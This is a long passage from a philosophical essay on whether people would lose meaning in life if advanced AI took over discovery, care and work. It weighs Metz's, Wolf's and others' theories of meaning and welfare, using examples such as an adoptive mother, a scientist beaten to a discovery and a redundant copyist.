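Wells suspects that the example of the couple works partly because it reminds readers of patriarchal marriages. When he imagines two teammates instead, he is less inclined to say that the one who makes the sacrifice has the less meaningful life. He accepts the other two verdicts, but thinks consequentialists can accept them too, by saying that a good result is better when somebody worked hard for it or when the person who produced it appreciates its worth. Since consequentialists can answer almost any counterexample this way, Wells concludes that counterexamples won't settle the dispute, and that philosophers should ask which theory explains meaning better.

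Wells is right that Metz hasn't refuted every form of consequentialism, but the surviving form leads to Metz's conclusion about automation. If hard work makes a result better, a malaria vaccine that people struggled to develop is a better outcome than an identical one from an AI, even if both save the same lives. A welfarist can't say this unless the struggle made somebody better off. So when we judge contented dependence, whether a theory gives human effort a value of its own matters more than whether we call it consequentialist.

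### Objections to the theory itself

In *Conceptualizing great meaning in life*, Landau (2013) argues that Metz's theory is too narrow. Mother Teresa saved people from dying of hunger and disease. Being alive is necessary for everything else people do, but it doesn't explain why they fall in love or what they study, so it isn't fundamental in Metz's sense. The same goes for Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. Landau doesn't think Metz can simply add necessary conditions to the theory, because the electricity workers who kept a physics laboratory running also provided a necessary condition, and we don't usually think that made their lives great.

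In reply, Metz imagines two other versions of Mother Teresa. One saves many people who she foresees will spend the rest of their lives in a coma, and the other saves many who she knows will spend theirs under excruciating torture. He thinks that neither gains great meaning, so keeping people alive can't be what made the original Mother Teresa's life great. He thinks it was great because she protected people who would go on to choose and pursue their own ends, which he takes to be fundamental to a human life. But a life in a coma or under torture is also not good for the person who has it, so the cases show that survival alone isn't enough without showing that choice is what was missing. Landau could say that Mother Teresa's greatness came from giving people lives that were good for them, which doesn't require any notion of fundamentality.

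Other critics question Metz's evidence. Tartaglia (2015), in *Metz's Quest for the Holy Grail*, argues that a life can be socially meaningful in several equally legitimate senses, that Metz studies only one of them, and that cultural specificity undermines even his account of that one. In a summary of his book for Morioka's collection *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015), Metz acknowledges that he tests theories largely against intuitions prominent in Anglo-American philosophy. He welcomes other approaches as additions to his own but denies that they should replace it.

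That is a reasonable defence of his project, but his choice of examples affects what the theory implies about AI. Metz chose people who did the kind of thing that wins Nobel Prizes, and a theory built to fit them will rank outstanding achievement highest. In contented dependence, AI would take over that kind of achievement. A philosopher who began with admired grandparents, monks or village elders might arrive at a theory on which AI threatens meaning much less.

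In *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, Kershnar uses an example to raise a similar worry. A peasant woman in a shtetl, a small Jewish town in Eastern Europe, accepts what her rabbi tells her and doesn't reason about anything very deep. She has a good marriage, three happy daughters, and a life full of love, laughter, family and tradition. Her great-granddaughter is an influential Harvard philosopher and a superb violinist, but she has a slightly strained relationship with her adopted daughter and much less love and laughter in her life. Kershnar thinks the peasant's life is more meaningful, and that Metz can't explain why because he puts reasoning at the centre of meaning. If Metz replies that the peasant's life is better but less meaningful, Kershnar wonders why anyone should care about meaning. He also objects that the full theory is a list of separate conditions, including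 originality, narrative unity and the avoidance of degradation, with nothing deeper uniting them and no clear way to compare lives that do well on different ones.

In *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value*, Metz (2014) compares his theory to Kant's moral theory, which has a single principle with many parts. He isn't confident that the peasant's life is the more meaningful, but he agrees that love gives it a good deal of meaning, and he argues that love is itself a use of reason. To love someone is to imagine what it is like to be her, be glad when her life goes well, act for her sake and think of the two of you as "we". People who love deeply also love someone's character, which is fundamental to how her life goes, and not just her looks.

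This reply allows the peasant's life to count as meaningful, and a mother who understands what drives each of her daughters is plausibly using her intelligence. But it also makes the idea of a fundamental condition much less selective. If one person's character counts as such a condition, nearly everyone who loves somebody is engaged with something fundamental. Mandela then differs from a good father mostly in how many people he helped and how hard it was.

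### What AI would leave for people to do

In the book, Metz says a life on earth doesn't lack meaning just because a being on another planet has a better one. An AI more intelligent than Einstein would therefore not make anyone's life less meaningful merely by existing, but it could do so by making the important discoveries first.

Suppose an AI finds a theory that unifies physics and explains it to anyone who asks. A woman spends ten years learning it until she understands it as well as any human can. Landau also discusses a case like this, pointing out that the first version of Metz's theory seems to give great meaning to people who merely study Einstein, some of whom may have to work harder than Einstein did. Metz agrees that they don't have great meaning, and revises the theory to require that a person both use reason well beyond what is characteristic of human beings and make an advance.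 The woman may meet the first condition, but she doesn't meet the second, because her learning doesn't advance physics. She still gains some meaning from understanding the theory. In his summary for Morioka's collection, Metz mentions learning alongside discovering as a source of great meaning, but this fits badly with his answer to Landau, which he argues for in more detail.

Metz ranks discovery above understanding for two reasons. A person who reasons in an original way gets further from her animal nature than one who follows somebody else's reasoning, and she also brings something new into the world. If someone refuses to look at a theory that an AI has already discovered and works it out by herself, her reasoning is as original as a discoverer's, but she adds nothing new. She would have part of what made Einstein's life great, but Metz doesn't say how much that part is worth.

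Getting an AI to make the discovery adds less meaning to a life than making it oneself. Metz considers someone who saves the earth by pressing a button that diverts an asteroid, when a billion other people would readily have pressed it. He allows that this might add some meaning to the person's life, but not great meaning. Someone who asks an AI to end malaria is in much the same position. But the people who built the AI did hard work that changed nearly everything about how people live, so on Metz's theory, theirs might be among the last great lives in science, provided they respected his moral constraints.

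Moral greatness would also become rarer, because there would be no apartheid to end and no one with leprosy left without care. Metz could not consistently object, since he wants his theory to capture the intuition that nobody should produce something bad for the sake of meaning so that good can come of it. It would be perverse to keep leprosy going in case another Mother Teresa came along. We can still value great lives highly, just as we can value courage highly without starting fires for people to be brave in. A welfarist would therefore go too far in arguing that great lives can't have very large value if we shouldn't keep any suffering for their sake.

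Art is less exposed than science to being made redundant by AI. Once someone has discovered a law of nature, nobody else can be the first to discover it, but *Guernica* still leaves room for a second great painting about war. A novelist who depended contentedly on AI could still write about love and death, and her observations might be revealing even if an AI wrote better novels. People would have less experience of war and poverty to draw on, but they would have a new subject in the AI that ran science, medicine and the economy. Such an AI would be responsible for much about human life, which makes it a fundamental condition by Metz's definition.

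Metz argues that if God existed, God would be like the chief executive of everything, and that orienting one's life towards God would be the central way to live profoundly. By the same reasoning, devotion to the AI might be a deep source of meaning. This is awkward for his account because, while people could plausibly find meaning in studying the AI or making art about it, it is much less plausible that they could find it in devotion. Metz could reply that God would be the creative source of human life and the AI would not. But his definition concerns how much else a condition causes or explains, so he would need a further reason to treat the AI differently.

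Ordinary meaning would survive better than great meaning, though more in some parts of life than in others. If Metz is right about love, the peasant woman would lose almost no meaning, because her love for her daughters would not become redundant if an AI also understood them. A nurse would lose more, because part of the meaning in her life comes from helping patients recover so that they can pursue their own plans, and in contented dependence they would recover without her.

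## The parent who gives up comfort, and whether meaning is part of welfare

Raising children is one of the most common sources of meaning in ordinary lives, and it can be very hard on the parents. Wolf considers a woman who adopts a child with severe disabilities. The adoption adds meaning to her life but also makes it more difficult and stressful, and leaves her more vulnerable to pain. Wolf asks whether this life is better for the woman than an easier, more pleasant one, and replies that "there may be no answer to this question".

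### What the adoption does for the parent

Wolf thinks that meaning and happiness are separate ingredients of a good life. If nothing determines how much meaning makes up for a given loss of happiness, the adoptive mother's life may be neither better nor worse for her than the easier one, nor exactly as good. Wolf doesn't mean that it is hard to find out which life is better.

Wolf (2009), in *Happiness and Meaning*, defines self-interest as interest in one's own good, which leaves open what that good includes. In her lectures, she argues that an enlightened view of self-interest includes meaning, so the mother is not simply giving up her own good for the child's. But the mother couldn't get that meaning by aiming at it, because meaning requires responding to values outside herself, which is hard for someone preoccupied with how meaningful her own life is.

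Wolf adds that the mother may not care whether she is better off. She is glad she adopted the child because she loves the child, just as Wolf sewed the butterfly costume out of love for her daughter. Wolf thinks we already treat such "reasons of love" differently from the pursuit of pleasure. We more readily forgive a professor for missing office hours to hear a philosophy lecture than to soak in a hot bath. We are also less likely to call an amateur musician extravagant for buying an expensive cello than for spending the same money on a television. These examples are modest evidence, because the lecture may make the professor a better teacher and other people may enjoy the cello.

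A hedonist would say that the answer to the question about the mother depends only on how the adoption changes the balance of pleasure and pain in her life. *Desire and Meaning in Life* describes a father, Phirose, who knows of studies in which people raising children have more moments of drudgery and fewer of pleasure than similar people without children. His own experience matches the studies, but he would still have children again if he had another life. If hedonism is true and the studies describe him correctly, Phirose made a sacrifice by having children. On a desire theory, or on an objective list that includes loving relationships, he may well be better off for having had them.

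In contented dependence, AI would do the exhausting part of the mother's work. If she lost some meaning as a result, the loss would make her worse off in some respect only if meaning is part of her welfare.

### Differences between meaning and happiness

Metz lists several differences between meaning and happiness besides the contrast between doing and feeling. A pleasant experience adds the same happiness whatever its cause, but creative work has more meaning if it comes from long training than from a pill. Luck alone could make someone happy, but to gain meaning a person must do something under her own control. It makes sense to admire people for what gives their lives meaning, but not for merely feeling pleasure. Van Gogh's life gained meaning when people came to love his paintings after his death, though this did not make him happier.

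The last difference concerns time. Metz adapts a thought experiment by Derek Parfit in which a patient wakes from surgery with amnesia. She learns that either she had a great deal of pleasure yesterday or she will have a little tomorrow. Metz expects most people to hope for the small pleasure still to come. But if either she saved someone's life yesterday or she will help an old lady across the street tomorrow, most people would rather have saved the life, even though the rescue is in the past.

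If that is right, the loss of meaning from automation would fall mainly on people born after it, who are also the least likely to notice the loss. A surgeon who retires because AI operates better than she does has still saved lives, and has as much reason as ever to be glad of it. Her granddaughter may be just as happy, but has no such accomplishment to look back on.

These differences are good evidence that meaning isn't happiness, but much weaker evidence that it isn't welfare. In another of Metz's examples, most people would rather have a spouse who will flirt with someone at a future party than one who has already had a long string of secret affairs. So people also care about past humiliations they never felt. But a deceived wife's welfare may also be lower than she thinks. People seem to care about the past as much as the future for all goods and harms that aren't experiences, and most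 theories of welfare include some of those.

### Kershnar's challenge and Metz's reply

Kershnar suspects that meaning is just objective welfare. Objective lists of what is good for people already include knowledge, agency, virtue and contact with reality, and he asks Metz whether meaning is something different from these. If it is, Kershnar can't see what it is or why anyone should want it. If it isn't, Metz has offered one more theory of welfare and must show that it is better than the existing ones. Kershnar adds that we can roughly compare knowledge with pleasure by imagining lives with more of one and less of the other, but we have much less idea how to compare knowledge with meaning.

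Metz replies with examples of sacrifice. An academic volunteers to be head of department and spends his days in dull meetings so that his colleagues can do research. He gives up objective goods as well as pleasure, but his life gains some meaning. A passenger on a sinking ship gives her place in the lifeboat to someone else, which is meaningful but does little to help her flourish. Metz concludes that meaning can increase when objective welfare decreases. He adds that meaning is sometimes worth dying for, whereas welfare always gives a person a reason to go on living.

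Hammerton, in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, answers that such a sacrifice can be good for the person who makes it on several theories of welfare. If the passenger wants to save the other person more than she wants everything a longer life would bring, giving up her seat is best for her on the desire theory. If moral excellence is on the objective list, she gains a great deal of it. Her death also prevents her from doing meaningful things later, so meaning can also count against a sacrifice.

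Even if Metz is right about the lifeboat, his examples show only that meaning can increase while welfare as a whole decreases. The same can happen with any ingredient of welfare. A student who gives up sleep and friends to study gains knowledge, which many philosophers count as part of welfare, but her life as a whole may go worse for her. To show that meaning is not part of welfare, Metz would need an example of someone who gains meaning without becoming better off in any respect, and it is hard to describe such a person without assuming that meaning isn't part of welfare.

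Metz may not want to show this. Woodard (2017), in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, points out that Metz and Wolf both think meaning contributes to a person's well-being. They can consistently also call it a distinct value, just as someone might think virtue is good for the virtuous without thinking it is merely a kind of welfare. On this view, the adoptive mother may be worse off overall but better off in one respect.

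### Kauppinen's argument that meaning is good for the person

Kauppinen, in *Meaningfulness and Time*, argues that meaning is part of well-being. He begins with Ernesto Guevara, who as a newly qualified doctor could have opened a comfortable practice in Buenos Aires, but left to work with the poor and became the guerrilla leader Che. Kauppinen supposes that the comfortable doctor would have had more pleasure, satisfied more of his desires and achieved more of his goals. He still thinks Che may have chosen the life that was better for Che himself.

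Guevara is a distracting example because readers disagree about the value of what he did, but Kauppinen also invents simpler lives. James drops out of school, works as a night janitor, finds $10 million, and spends the next decade enjoying life in Manhattan. Maria grows up with an alcoholic father and a sick mother, studies at night, discovers a new way to synthesise proteins, and becomes a professor known for supporting poor students. Kauppinen asks us to assume that both lives contain the same pattern of pleasure, and to ignore what Maria does for other people. He thinks Maria's life is better for her than James's is for him, because her efforts led to something valuable. He even ranks James below Joan, who founds a clinic in Africa, watches soldiers destroy it, and ends up dejected in a repetitive night job.

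James is a better guide to contented dependence than the drugged or deluded people in many other examples. His wealth comes without effort, he enjoys it, and nobody is fooling him. But it isn't clear that the comparison concerns welfare. Kauppinen asks readers which life it would be "better to have lived", not simply which they would prefer to lead for their own sake. A reader might choose Maria's life because it is more admirable, without thinking that it went better for her. The ranking of Joan strengthens this doubt, because a friend who cared only about how well things went for you would surely hesitate to wish you Joan's life instead of James's. The examples give some reason to think that a life can be good in ways that go beyond pleasure, but they don't settle whether those ways are part of welfare.

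In a later paper, *Meaning and Happiness*, Kauppinen (2014) connects felt meaning with happiness. He thinks a life has meaning to the extent that pride, fulfilment and confident hope would be fitting, whether or not the person has these feelings. On this view, a man who fills in timesheets that get shredded unread has very little meaning in his life, however much he enjoys it. Kauppinen thinks happiness consists of mostly positive moods, emotions and pleasures, which count more the more they shape what the person notices, wants and decides. Pride in the past and confidence about the future shape these strongly, so he considers felt meaning a central part of happiness.

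This affects what we can stipulate about contented dependence. On Kauppinen's view, people living that way might enjoy every day and still be less happy than they could be, because they have no sense that their lives are going anywhere. If we stipulate that they are as happy as possible, we also stipulate that they have that sense. The remaining question is whether their pride and hope fit what they are doing.

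### Whether meaning is a value of its own

On what Woodard calls the consensus view, meaning has final value that doesn't reduce to welfare, morality or any mixture of other values. He counts David Matheson, who calls meaning a further dimension of value, among the view's defenders.

Woodard doubts that anyone has yet successfully defended both parts of the consensus at once. In ordinary thought, nothing has less meaning than a meaningless activity such as rolling Sisyphus's stone, whereas suffering, injustice and ugliness can always get worse. If meaning has a lowest point and the other values don't, it is probably distinct from them, but it also looks less like a final value and more like importance, which both very good and very bad things have. Metz removes the lowest point by saying that some acts, such as blowing up the Sphinx, subtract meaning. That makes meaning resemble other final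 values, but Woodard thinks the moral badness of such acts, or the beauty and knowledge they destroy, already explains what is wrong with them.

Woodard doesn't claim that this dilemma is decisive, and having a lowest point may be less unusual than he suggests. Nobody can have fewer than zero friends, yet friendship is on most lists of final goods. Having an enemy seems to be a separate misfortune, though someone might count enemies as negative friends.

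Woodard suggests that meaning may be valuable only for what it causes. People tend to find activities meaningful when they really are, just as they tend to laugh at jokes that really are funny. This sense of meaning motivates them, makes difficult work satisfying, and helps them see their lives as a connected whole. If meaning is valuable only for these effects, people in contented dependence have lost something useful but can get its benefits in other ways.

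To test this, Woodard imagines two torturers who commit the same acts. Eugene does whatever he is told. Frederick takes part only because he is researching and re-enacting the methods of the Spanish Inquisition, a complex project that demands planning and skill. Woodard assumes that Frederick's activity has more meaning than Eugene's. If meaning had final value, this should make Frederick's torturing at least slightly less bad, but Woodard finds it hard to believe that it is better in any way.

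Wolf and Metz would deny that Frederick's project has the meaning Woodard attributes to it. Most people would probably agree with them, given what Prinzing and colleagues found about immoral lives. Woodard replies that if only activities that are good in other ways can have meaning, it is hard to distinguish meaning from virtue or welfare. But a cellist's devotion to music isn't a moral virtue, and whether it is good for her is the question in dispute. So the examples of the torturers give little reason to abandon the consensus view unless one already agrees with Woodard about Frederick.

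Another philosopher, Stevenson, explains meaning by what a life does for the welfare of others. On this account, the adoptive mother's life gains meaning because the child fares better, whatever happens to her own comfort. A welfarist can easily accept this account, since it appeals only to welfare. The account also suggests that losing meaning in contented dependence might not matter much, because the child fares just as well when AI provides the care, and so the welfare that made the mother's work valuable still exists.

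Hammerton takes Kershnar's suspicion seriously because theories of meaning and theories of welfare often include the same goods, such as love, knowledge and achievement. He therefore distinguishes the two by how the goods add up. In his view, the meaning in a life depends only on the total quantity of these goods, because that determines the mark the person makes on the world. Welfare also depends on the balance between different goods, an idea he takes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka.

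Suppose a researcher's life contains 3 units of love and 8 of achievement, and she could instead lead a life with 5 of each. The research life has more meaning, because its total is 11 rather than 10, but the balanced life may be better for her. Hammerton sees this choice in the life of Charles Darwin, who regretted in old age that he had stopped reading poetry, and in that of Derek Parfit, who took two vacations with his partner in thirty-five years and became one of the most influential moral philosophers of his time. The adoptive mother may face it too. If she gains a great deal of love but has to give up music, friends and study, her life may have more meaning but go less well for her. Hammerton's account would often give an answer where Wolf thinks there may be none.

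On Hammerton's account, automation could also reduce meaning while increasing welfare. If AI takes over the researcher's field and she spends the freed time with her family, moving from 3 units of love and 8 of achievement to 5 of each, she loses one unit of meaning but may be better off. If her achievement falls from 8 to 2 and nothing replaces it, she loses both meaning and welfare. Hammerton doesn't say how to measure a unit of love, and one could object that he has described two ways of adding up a single set of values. But he shows that someone can lose meaning without losing welfare even if hedonism is false.

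### When losing meaning means losing welfare

Leaving aside Hammerton's account, we can accept any of the three theories of welfare and either count meaning as part of welfare or not. In the table, we assume that people have as much pleasure as before.

| Theory of welfare | If meaning is outside welfare | If meaning is part of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Losing meaning costs no welfare. | Only felt meaning can be part of welfare, because only experiences count. A person whose projects lose their worth, but who feels the same, loses no welfare. |
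| Desire satisfaction | This is the position of someone who wants neither meaning nor the things that give it. Losing meaning costs them no welfare. | This is the position of someone who wants a meaningful life. Losing meaning lowers their welfare, even if they never find out. |
| Objective list | Losing meaning costs no welfare in itself, but the same change may take away achievement or another good on the list. | Losing meaning lowers welfare in one respect, whatever people feel or want. Gains in other goods may outweigh it. |

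So people can lose meaning without losing welfare if hedonism is true, if they don't want meaning, or if meaning is missing from the list and they keep the goods that are on it. Aaron Smuts's view is close to the top left of the table. Hammerton reports that Smuts counts experiences toward welfare, and achievement and contact with reality toward meaning. Hammerton objects that if scientists kidnapped someone in his sleep and gave him a perfect illusion of his ordinary life, they would harm him even if he never noticed. That seems right, but the kidnapping involves deception, which contented dependence rules out.

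Wolf and Kauppinen belong at the bottom right. Because they count meaning as one ingredient of welfare, they have to say that people who lose it in contented dependence lose something that is good for them, though perhaps those people gain enough health, safety and pleasure to make up for it.

According to desire theories, losing meaning doesn't lower people's welfare if they have stopped wanting it. A society could therefore protect its members' welfare by raising children who never want to be useful, which is awkward for anyone who wants to prevent the loss of meaning. Counting only fully informed desires might not solve this problem, because fully informed people might not want meaning either.

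### The objection that a loss to nobody is no loss

A welfarist who holds that meaning is outside welfare can use a simple example to argue against worrying about it. Suppose an official offers a more meaningful life to the man who spends his days on the beach eating peaches. He asks whether it would be better for him, and she says it wouldn't, even slightly. She gives the same answer when he asks about his daughter, his neighbours and anyone yet to be born. She can still insist that the world would contain more of something valuable, but it is hard to see why he should bother with a change that would do no good to him or anyone he loves.

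Blinding everyone who can see would make them equal to the blind, but most people would find nothing good in that, because it would help nobody. By the same reasoning, the welfarist says, a contented humanity has nothing to regret if it has lost only a kind of value whose absence harms no one.

Wolf and Kauppinen can accept the principle and deny that it applies, because they think the man on the beach *is* worse off in one respect. They must assume that something can be good for a person who doesn't enjoy it and wouldn't want it after careful thought. Many people believe this about a friend who has settled for too little. But this reply doesn't show that the man is worse off overall, since he may have gained more in other respects than he has lost.

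The principle is also too strong. Technology on this scale would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. If those people had painful lives that were barely worth living, the technology would not have made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. The outcome would still be bad. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It gives welfarists a reason to compare how well people's lives go, whoever the people are, instead of asking whether any particular person is worse off. Hardly anyone would dispute this correction, but it does little to help the critic, because the corrected principle still implies no loss if later generations have as much welfare as earlier ones.

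Metz could say that meaning makes a life better without making it better for the person, as moral goodness might. People who agree that James's life went as well for him as Maria's did for her may still think hers was the better life. This argument assumes that their admiration for her life responds to a real value. A welfarist will say that this admiration, like the value people place on being useful, no longer serves a purpose once AI provides the results.

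Wolf gives a different argument against welfarism in her lecture "Good-For-Nothings". Bramble sets out her arguments and disputes them in *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*. There is more great art than anyone has time for, so if Anthony Trollope had never written *Barchester Towers*, its readers would have read something equally good. Hardly anyone but Trollope is better off overall because the book exists. Wolf still thinks it is good that he wrote it, and not only because it gave him something to do. If she is right, some things are good without making anyone better off, and meaning could be one of them.

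Bramble's first answer is that nearly every great work means more to some people than any substitute would have, as Joanna Newsom's songs do to him. His second is that a welfarist can count a thing as good if it makes someone better off in some way, even if a substitute would have done as much for them overall. *Barchester Towers*, for example, gives its readers pleasures and insights that *Middlemarch* doesn't. These answers explain most of the value of novels by welfare alone. A critic of contented dependence who relies on Wolf's argument has to believe that beauty would be good even if it never did anything for anyone.

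But another part of Bramble's defence makes it harder to infer that contented people have lost no welfare. Wolf says that many people enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than *Middlemarch* but would be better off reading *Middlemarch*. Bramble explains this by pleasure alone, arguing that great novels give the greater pleasures to readers who understand them, and that some of the greatest pleasures are hard to notice. He quotes a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never given his sense of smell a thought until he lost it and found his whole world poorer. Someone born without a sense of smell wouldn't notice the lack. Similarly, people who have never done anything that others needed might sincerely say they are satisfied while missing a pleasure they have no idea of. So even a hedonist can't conclude that satisfied people have lost nothing without also stipulating that they have as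 much pleasure as people had before, including the kinds that people rarely notice.

Another possible reply draws on Wolf's reasons of love, which show that people don't judge their lives only by their own welfare. The adoptive mother doesn't ask what the adoption does for her. But she cares largely about her child's welfare, which a welfarist cares about too. If an AI could cure the child, she would want the cure, even if it left her with an easier and less meaningful life. A mother who hoped the cure would fail, so that her child would go on needing her, would no longer be acting out of love.

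## The scientist beaten to a discovery, and whether redundancy removes meaning

If an AI cures a sick child, the child's mother still has the child to love. A scientist who spent her career looking for the cure loses more, because her search no longer has a purpose. Wolf's essay "The Meanings of Lives" discusses a similar case, in which other scientists make the discovery first.

### The Blob, the Useless and the Bankrupt

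In the essay, Wolf describes lives that most people would call meaningless and asks what is missing from each. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolf on the Meaning of Life*, a philosophy course handout, groups her examples under three names. The Blob spends day after day watching sitcoms and drinking beer. The Useless are active but have no worthwhile aim. They include the idle rich, who hop from one amusement to the next, and a pig farmer who buys land to grow corn to feed pigs so that he can buy more land. The Bankrupt put their lives into something that comes to nothing. One builds a company to leave to his children, but a new technology makes its product obsolete shortly before he retires. Another is devoted to a relationship that turns out to be a fraud. The scientist is also Bankrupt, because her life's work becomes useless when someone else announces a breakthrough weeks before her research would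 have yielded the same result.

Wolf concludes that a meaningful life is "actively and at least somewhat successfully engaged" in projects of positive value. The Blob isn't actively engaged in anything, the Useless pursue projects that lack value, and the Bankrupt fail at theirs.

People living in contented dependence could avoid being Blobs by keeping busy, and Useless by caring about medicine or physics instead of amusements. It would be harder to avoid being Bankrupt. The scientist is the best guide to their situation because so little has gone wrong in her life. Nobody has deceived her, her research was sound, and the world has the result she wanted it to have. If her life has lost meaning, it must be because someone else made her work redundant.

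### Wolf's second thoughts about the scientist

In her replies to the commentators on her lectures, Wolf judges the scientist less harshly. John Koethe, a poet and philosopher, had pointed out that a "project of objective value" might mean a valuable kind of project or one that succeeds. Someone who writes bad poems has still taken up a valuable kind of project. Wolf answers that both matter. A scientist might naturally think she had wasted her life if a colleague superseded her results, and Wolf takes this as evidence that success has something to do with meaning. But she also thinks most of us would try to talk the scientist out of that view.

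We could tell the scientist that she took part in science, which advances only because many people work on many problems at once. She probably taught and encouraged students and technicians. Her creativity, patience and discipline arguably had value in themselves, and her failure may lead her to a better project.

Some of Wolf's consolations would be lost in contented dependence. Science would no longer depend on a community of people to advance, so a scientist could not advance it by taking part in that community. A failed project could hardly lead to discoveries that an AI would otherwise miss. Two consolations would survive, at least in part. The scientist could still exercise her talents, and she could still help her students, although she would be training them for work that nobody needed. Both concern what research does for the people who do it.

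Wolf also defends failed projects more generally. She argues that people often achieve something of value just by committing to a project and striving for it, if its success would have been valuable for more than their own sake. Stauffenberg's plot against Hitler is her best example. Even if the world had never heard of it, she says, his vision, integrity and courage would have given him reason to be proud.

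This defence works for people who might have succeeded. Stauffenberg had at least a slight hope of killing Hitler, and he couldn't have tried to if he had known Hitler was already dead. Similarly, a researcher can't try to give the world a cure she knows it already has. She can try to work it out for herself, but that is a different project, and nobody else benefits if it succeeds. Wolf's scientist didn't know others would beat her, so she could strive for the cure until the announcement. People who grew up in contented dependence couldn't strive in the same way, because they would know from the start that they would be beaten.

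### The copyist of *War and Peace*

One character in Wolf's lectures does know from the start that his work is redundant. He lives to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace*. Wolf allows that one more copy of a masterpiece may be worth something, but the book is easy to find in libraries and bookshops, and she doesn't think an extra copy merits his time and energy.

The copyist is redundant, but his work is also mechanical, and either fact might explain why it seems to have so little meaning. To separate the two, we can compare him with a monk who copied books before the invention of printing. The monk's work was just as mechanical, but if he had stopped, some readers might have had to do without the books he copied. Most people would probably say that his work had more meaning. His faith may be part of the reason, since he may have regarded copying as a form of worship, but the work still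 seems more meaningful than the copyist's if we imagine a monk who had no such thoughts and simply wanted people to have books.

The modern copyist's work seems to have less meaning than the monk's even if somebody reads the copy. If a neighbour borrows it instead of going to the library, the copyist has enabled her to read Tolstoy, just as the monk enabled others to read, but she would have read the same novel that week anyway. So redundancy appears to remove some meaning, at least from work that has little else to recommend it.

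### Beaten, replaceable and outmatched

A person's work on a project can be redundant in three ways. She is *beaten* if somebody else produces the result first. She is *replaceable* if she produces it but others would have done it equally well. She is *outmatched* if she produces it but others would have done it better, which means something is lost when she does it.

Suppose a treatment saves 10 lives a day from the day it is released. Ruth, a researcher, is working on it, and so is a rival laboratory. We count the lives saved over 100 days, starting on the day the rival's treatment is ready or would have been.

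- **Beaten.** The rival releases the treatment on the first day, and Ruth would have been ready 20 days later. The treatment saves 1,000 people, but Ruth's work saves none of them.
- **Replaceable.** Ruth releases the treatment on the first day. The rival would have released an equally good one that day, but abandons it when it hears of hers. Ruth's work saves 1,000 people, and the rival would have saved the same number without her.
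- **Outmatched.** Ruth wins the only available funding and releases the treatment after 20 days. It saves 800 people in the remaining 80 days. With the funding, the rival would have been ready on the first day and would have saved 1,000. Ruth's work saves 800 people, but 200 others die because of the delay.

| Ruth's position | Lives her work saves | Lives saved in total | Lives saved without her | Difference she makes |
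|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beaten | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Replaceable | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Outmatched | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | −200 |

When the rival beats Ruth, the winner's contribution is also smaller than it looks. The rival's treatment saves 1,000 people, but Ruth's would have saved 800 without it, so the rival makes a difference of 200 lives. If Ruth had been only one day behind, the difference would have been 10 lives.

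The table also leaves out the value of having Ruth as a reserve. If the rival had a one in ten chance of failing completely, and her work would then have saved 800 lives, it would have saved 80 on average. So a scientist beaten to a discovery may have been doing something useful all along. The same would be true of surgeons who kept up their skills in case the machines broke down, but only while a breakdown was a real possibility.

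### Causing a result and making a difference

On one view, a person gains meaning from what she causes, even if it would have happened without her. Ruth then gains a great deal of meaning when she is replaceable, but none from saving lives when the rival beats her. On another view, a person gains meaning from the difference she makes, so Ruth gains none from saving lives in either case.

Both views concern outcomes. Nyholm and Rüther contrast outcome-based accounts of meaning with accounts that stress features of the action, such as the intention to pursue something meaningful. If only Ruth's intentions counted, and she didn't know about the rival, her life would have the same amount of meaning in all three cases. That may seem too generous when her work saves nobody. An account based on intentions would also help only people who didn't know they were redundant, because someone who knows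 that her work will save no additional lives can't intend it to save any.

The causing view explains why we admire a lifeguard who swims out and saves a drowning child while a colleague stands ready to go instead, since she still caused the rescue. The difference view has trouble with this case, and even more with one in which two passers-by lift a car off a child together when either could have lifted it alone. If meaning depended on the difference each made, neither would have gained any from the rescue, which is hard to believe.

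But the causing view has a strange implication when Ruth is outmatched. She gets credit for saving 800 lives, although 200 more people would have lived if she had never applied for the funding. If she knew this and applied anyway, it would be odd to congratulate her on the 800. Defenders of the view can subtract something for the deaths, but then they have to consider what would have happened without Ruth, which wasn't supposed to matter. The causing view also can't easily explain why the monk's copying has more meaning than that of the copyist with the neighbour.

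Metz's example of diverting an asteroid by pressing a button doesn't settle whether redundancy removes meaning, because the person who presses it is replaceable and also makes hardly any effort. We would surely admire a team that had worked for twenty years to divert the asteroid, even if another team had been just as close to success.

Most nurses, teachers and bus drivers already know that somebody else would do their job if they left, and few of them seem to conclude that their work is meaningless. They can think of themselves as members of a group that people need. If both lifeguards stayed on the beach, the child would drown. Likewise, if Ruth and her rival had both chosen other careers, nobody would have released the treatment, so together they made a difference of 1,000 lives.

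In contented dependence, the whole group would be redundant. Suppose a robot patrols the beach and always reaches swimmers in time. A lifeguard gets to the child slightly before the robot and pulls him out. She has still caused the rescue, and she may have been just as brave. But many people would wonder why she hadn't left it to the robot, and would admire her less than the lifeguard whose only substitute was a colleague. So the fact that people don't mind being replaceable today is weak evidence that they would lose nothing when AI could replace all of them at once.

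The most plausible conclusion is that making a difference is one source of meaning in a project, and doing the work well oneself is another. A person who no longer makes a difference can still find meaning in doing the work well, and how much depends on what the work was like apart from its results. The copyist keeps almost none, while the redundant translator keeps much more because she still has to understand a novel and find words for it.

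How AI would make people redundant also matters. It would beat them to most discoveries, so they would neither produce the result nor make a difference. In work that one person does for another, such as surgery, people could more often still do the job, but less well than AI. A surgeon who is slightly worse than the machine could keep operating only if patients accepted a greater risk for the sake of her vocation, and few would. A host who cooks a worse dinner than the machine would also leaves her friends worse off, but they won't mind. The more a result matters, the stronger the reason to leave it to whoever is best at producing it, so people would most easily keep the roles whose results matter least.

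### The achievement gap

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have applied similar ideas to paid work. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, sets out their argument from 2021 and replies to it. They start from Wolf's theory of meaning and use the work of Gwen Bradford, a philosopher who has written about achievement, to explain why achievements make work meaningful. Four things matter:

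- the value of what the person produces
- the nature of the person's causal contribution to it
- what it costs the person to commit herself to producing it
- whether she acts voluntarily

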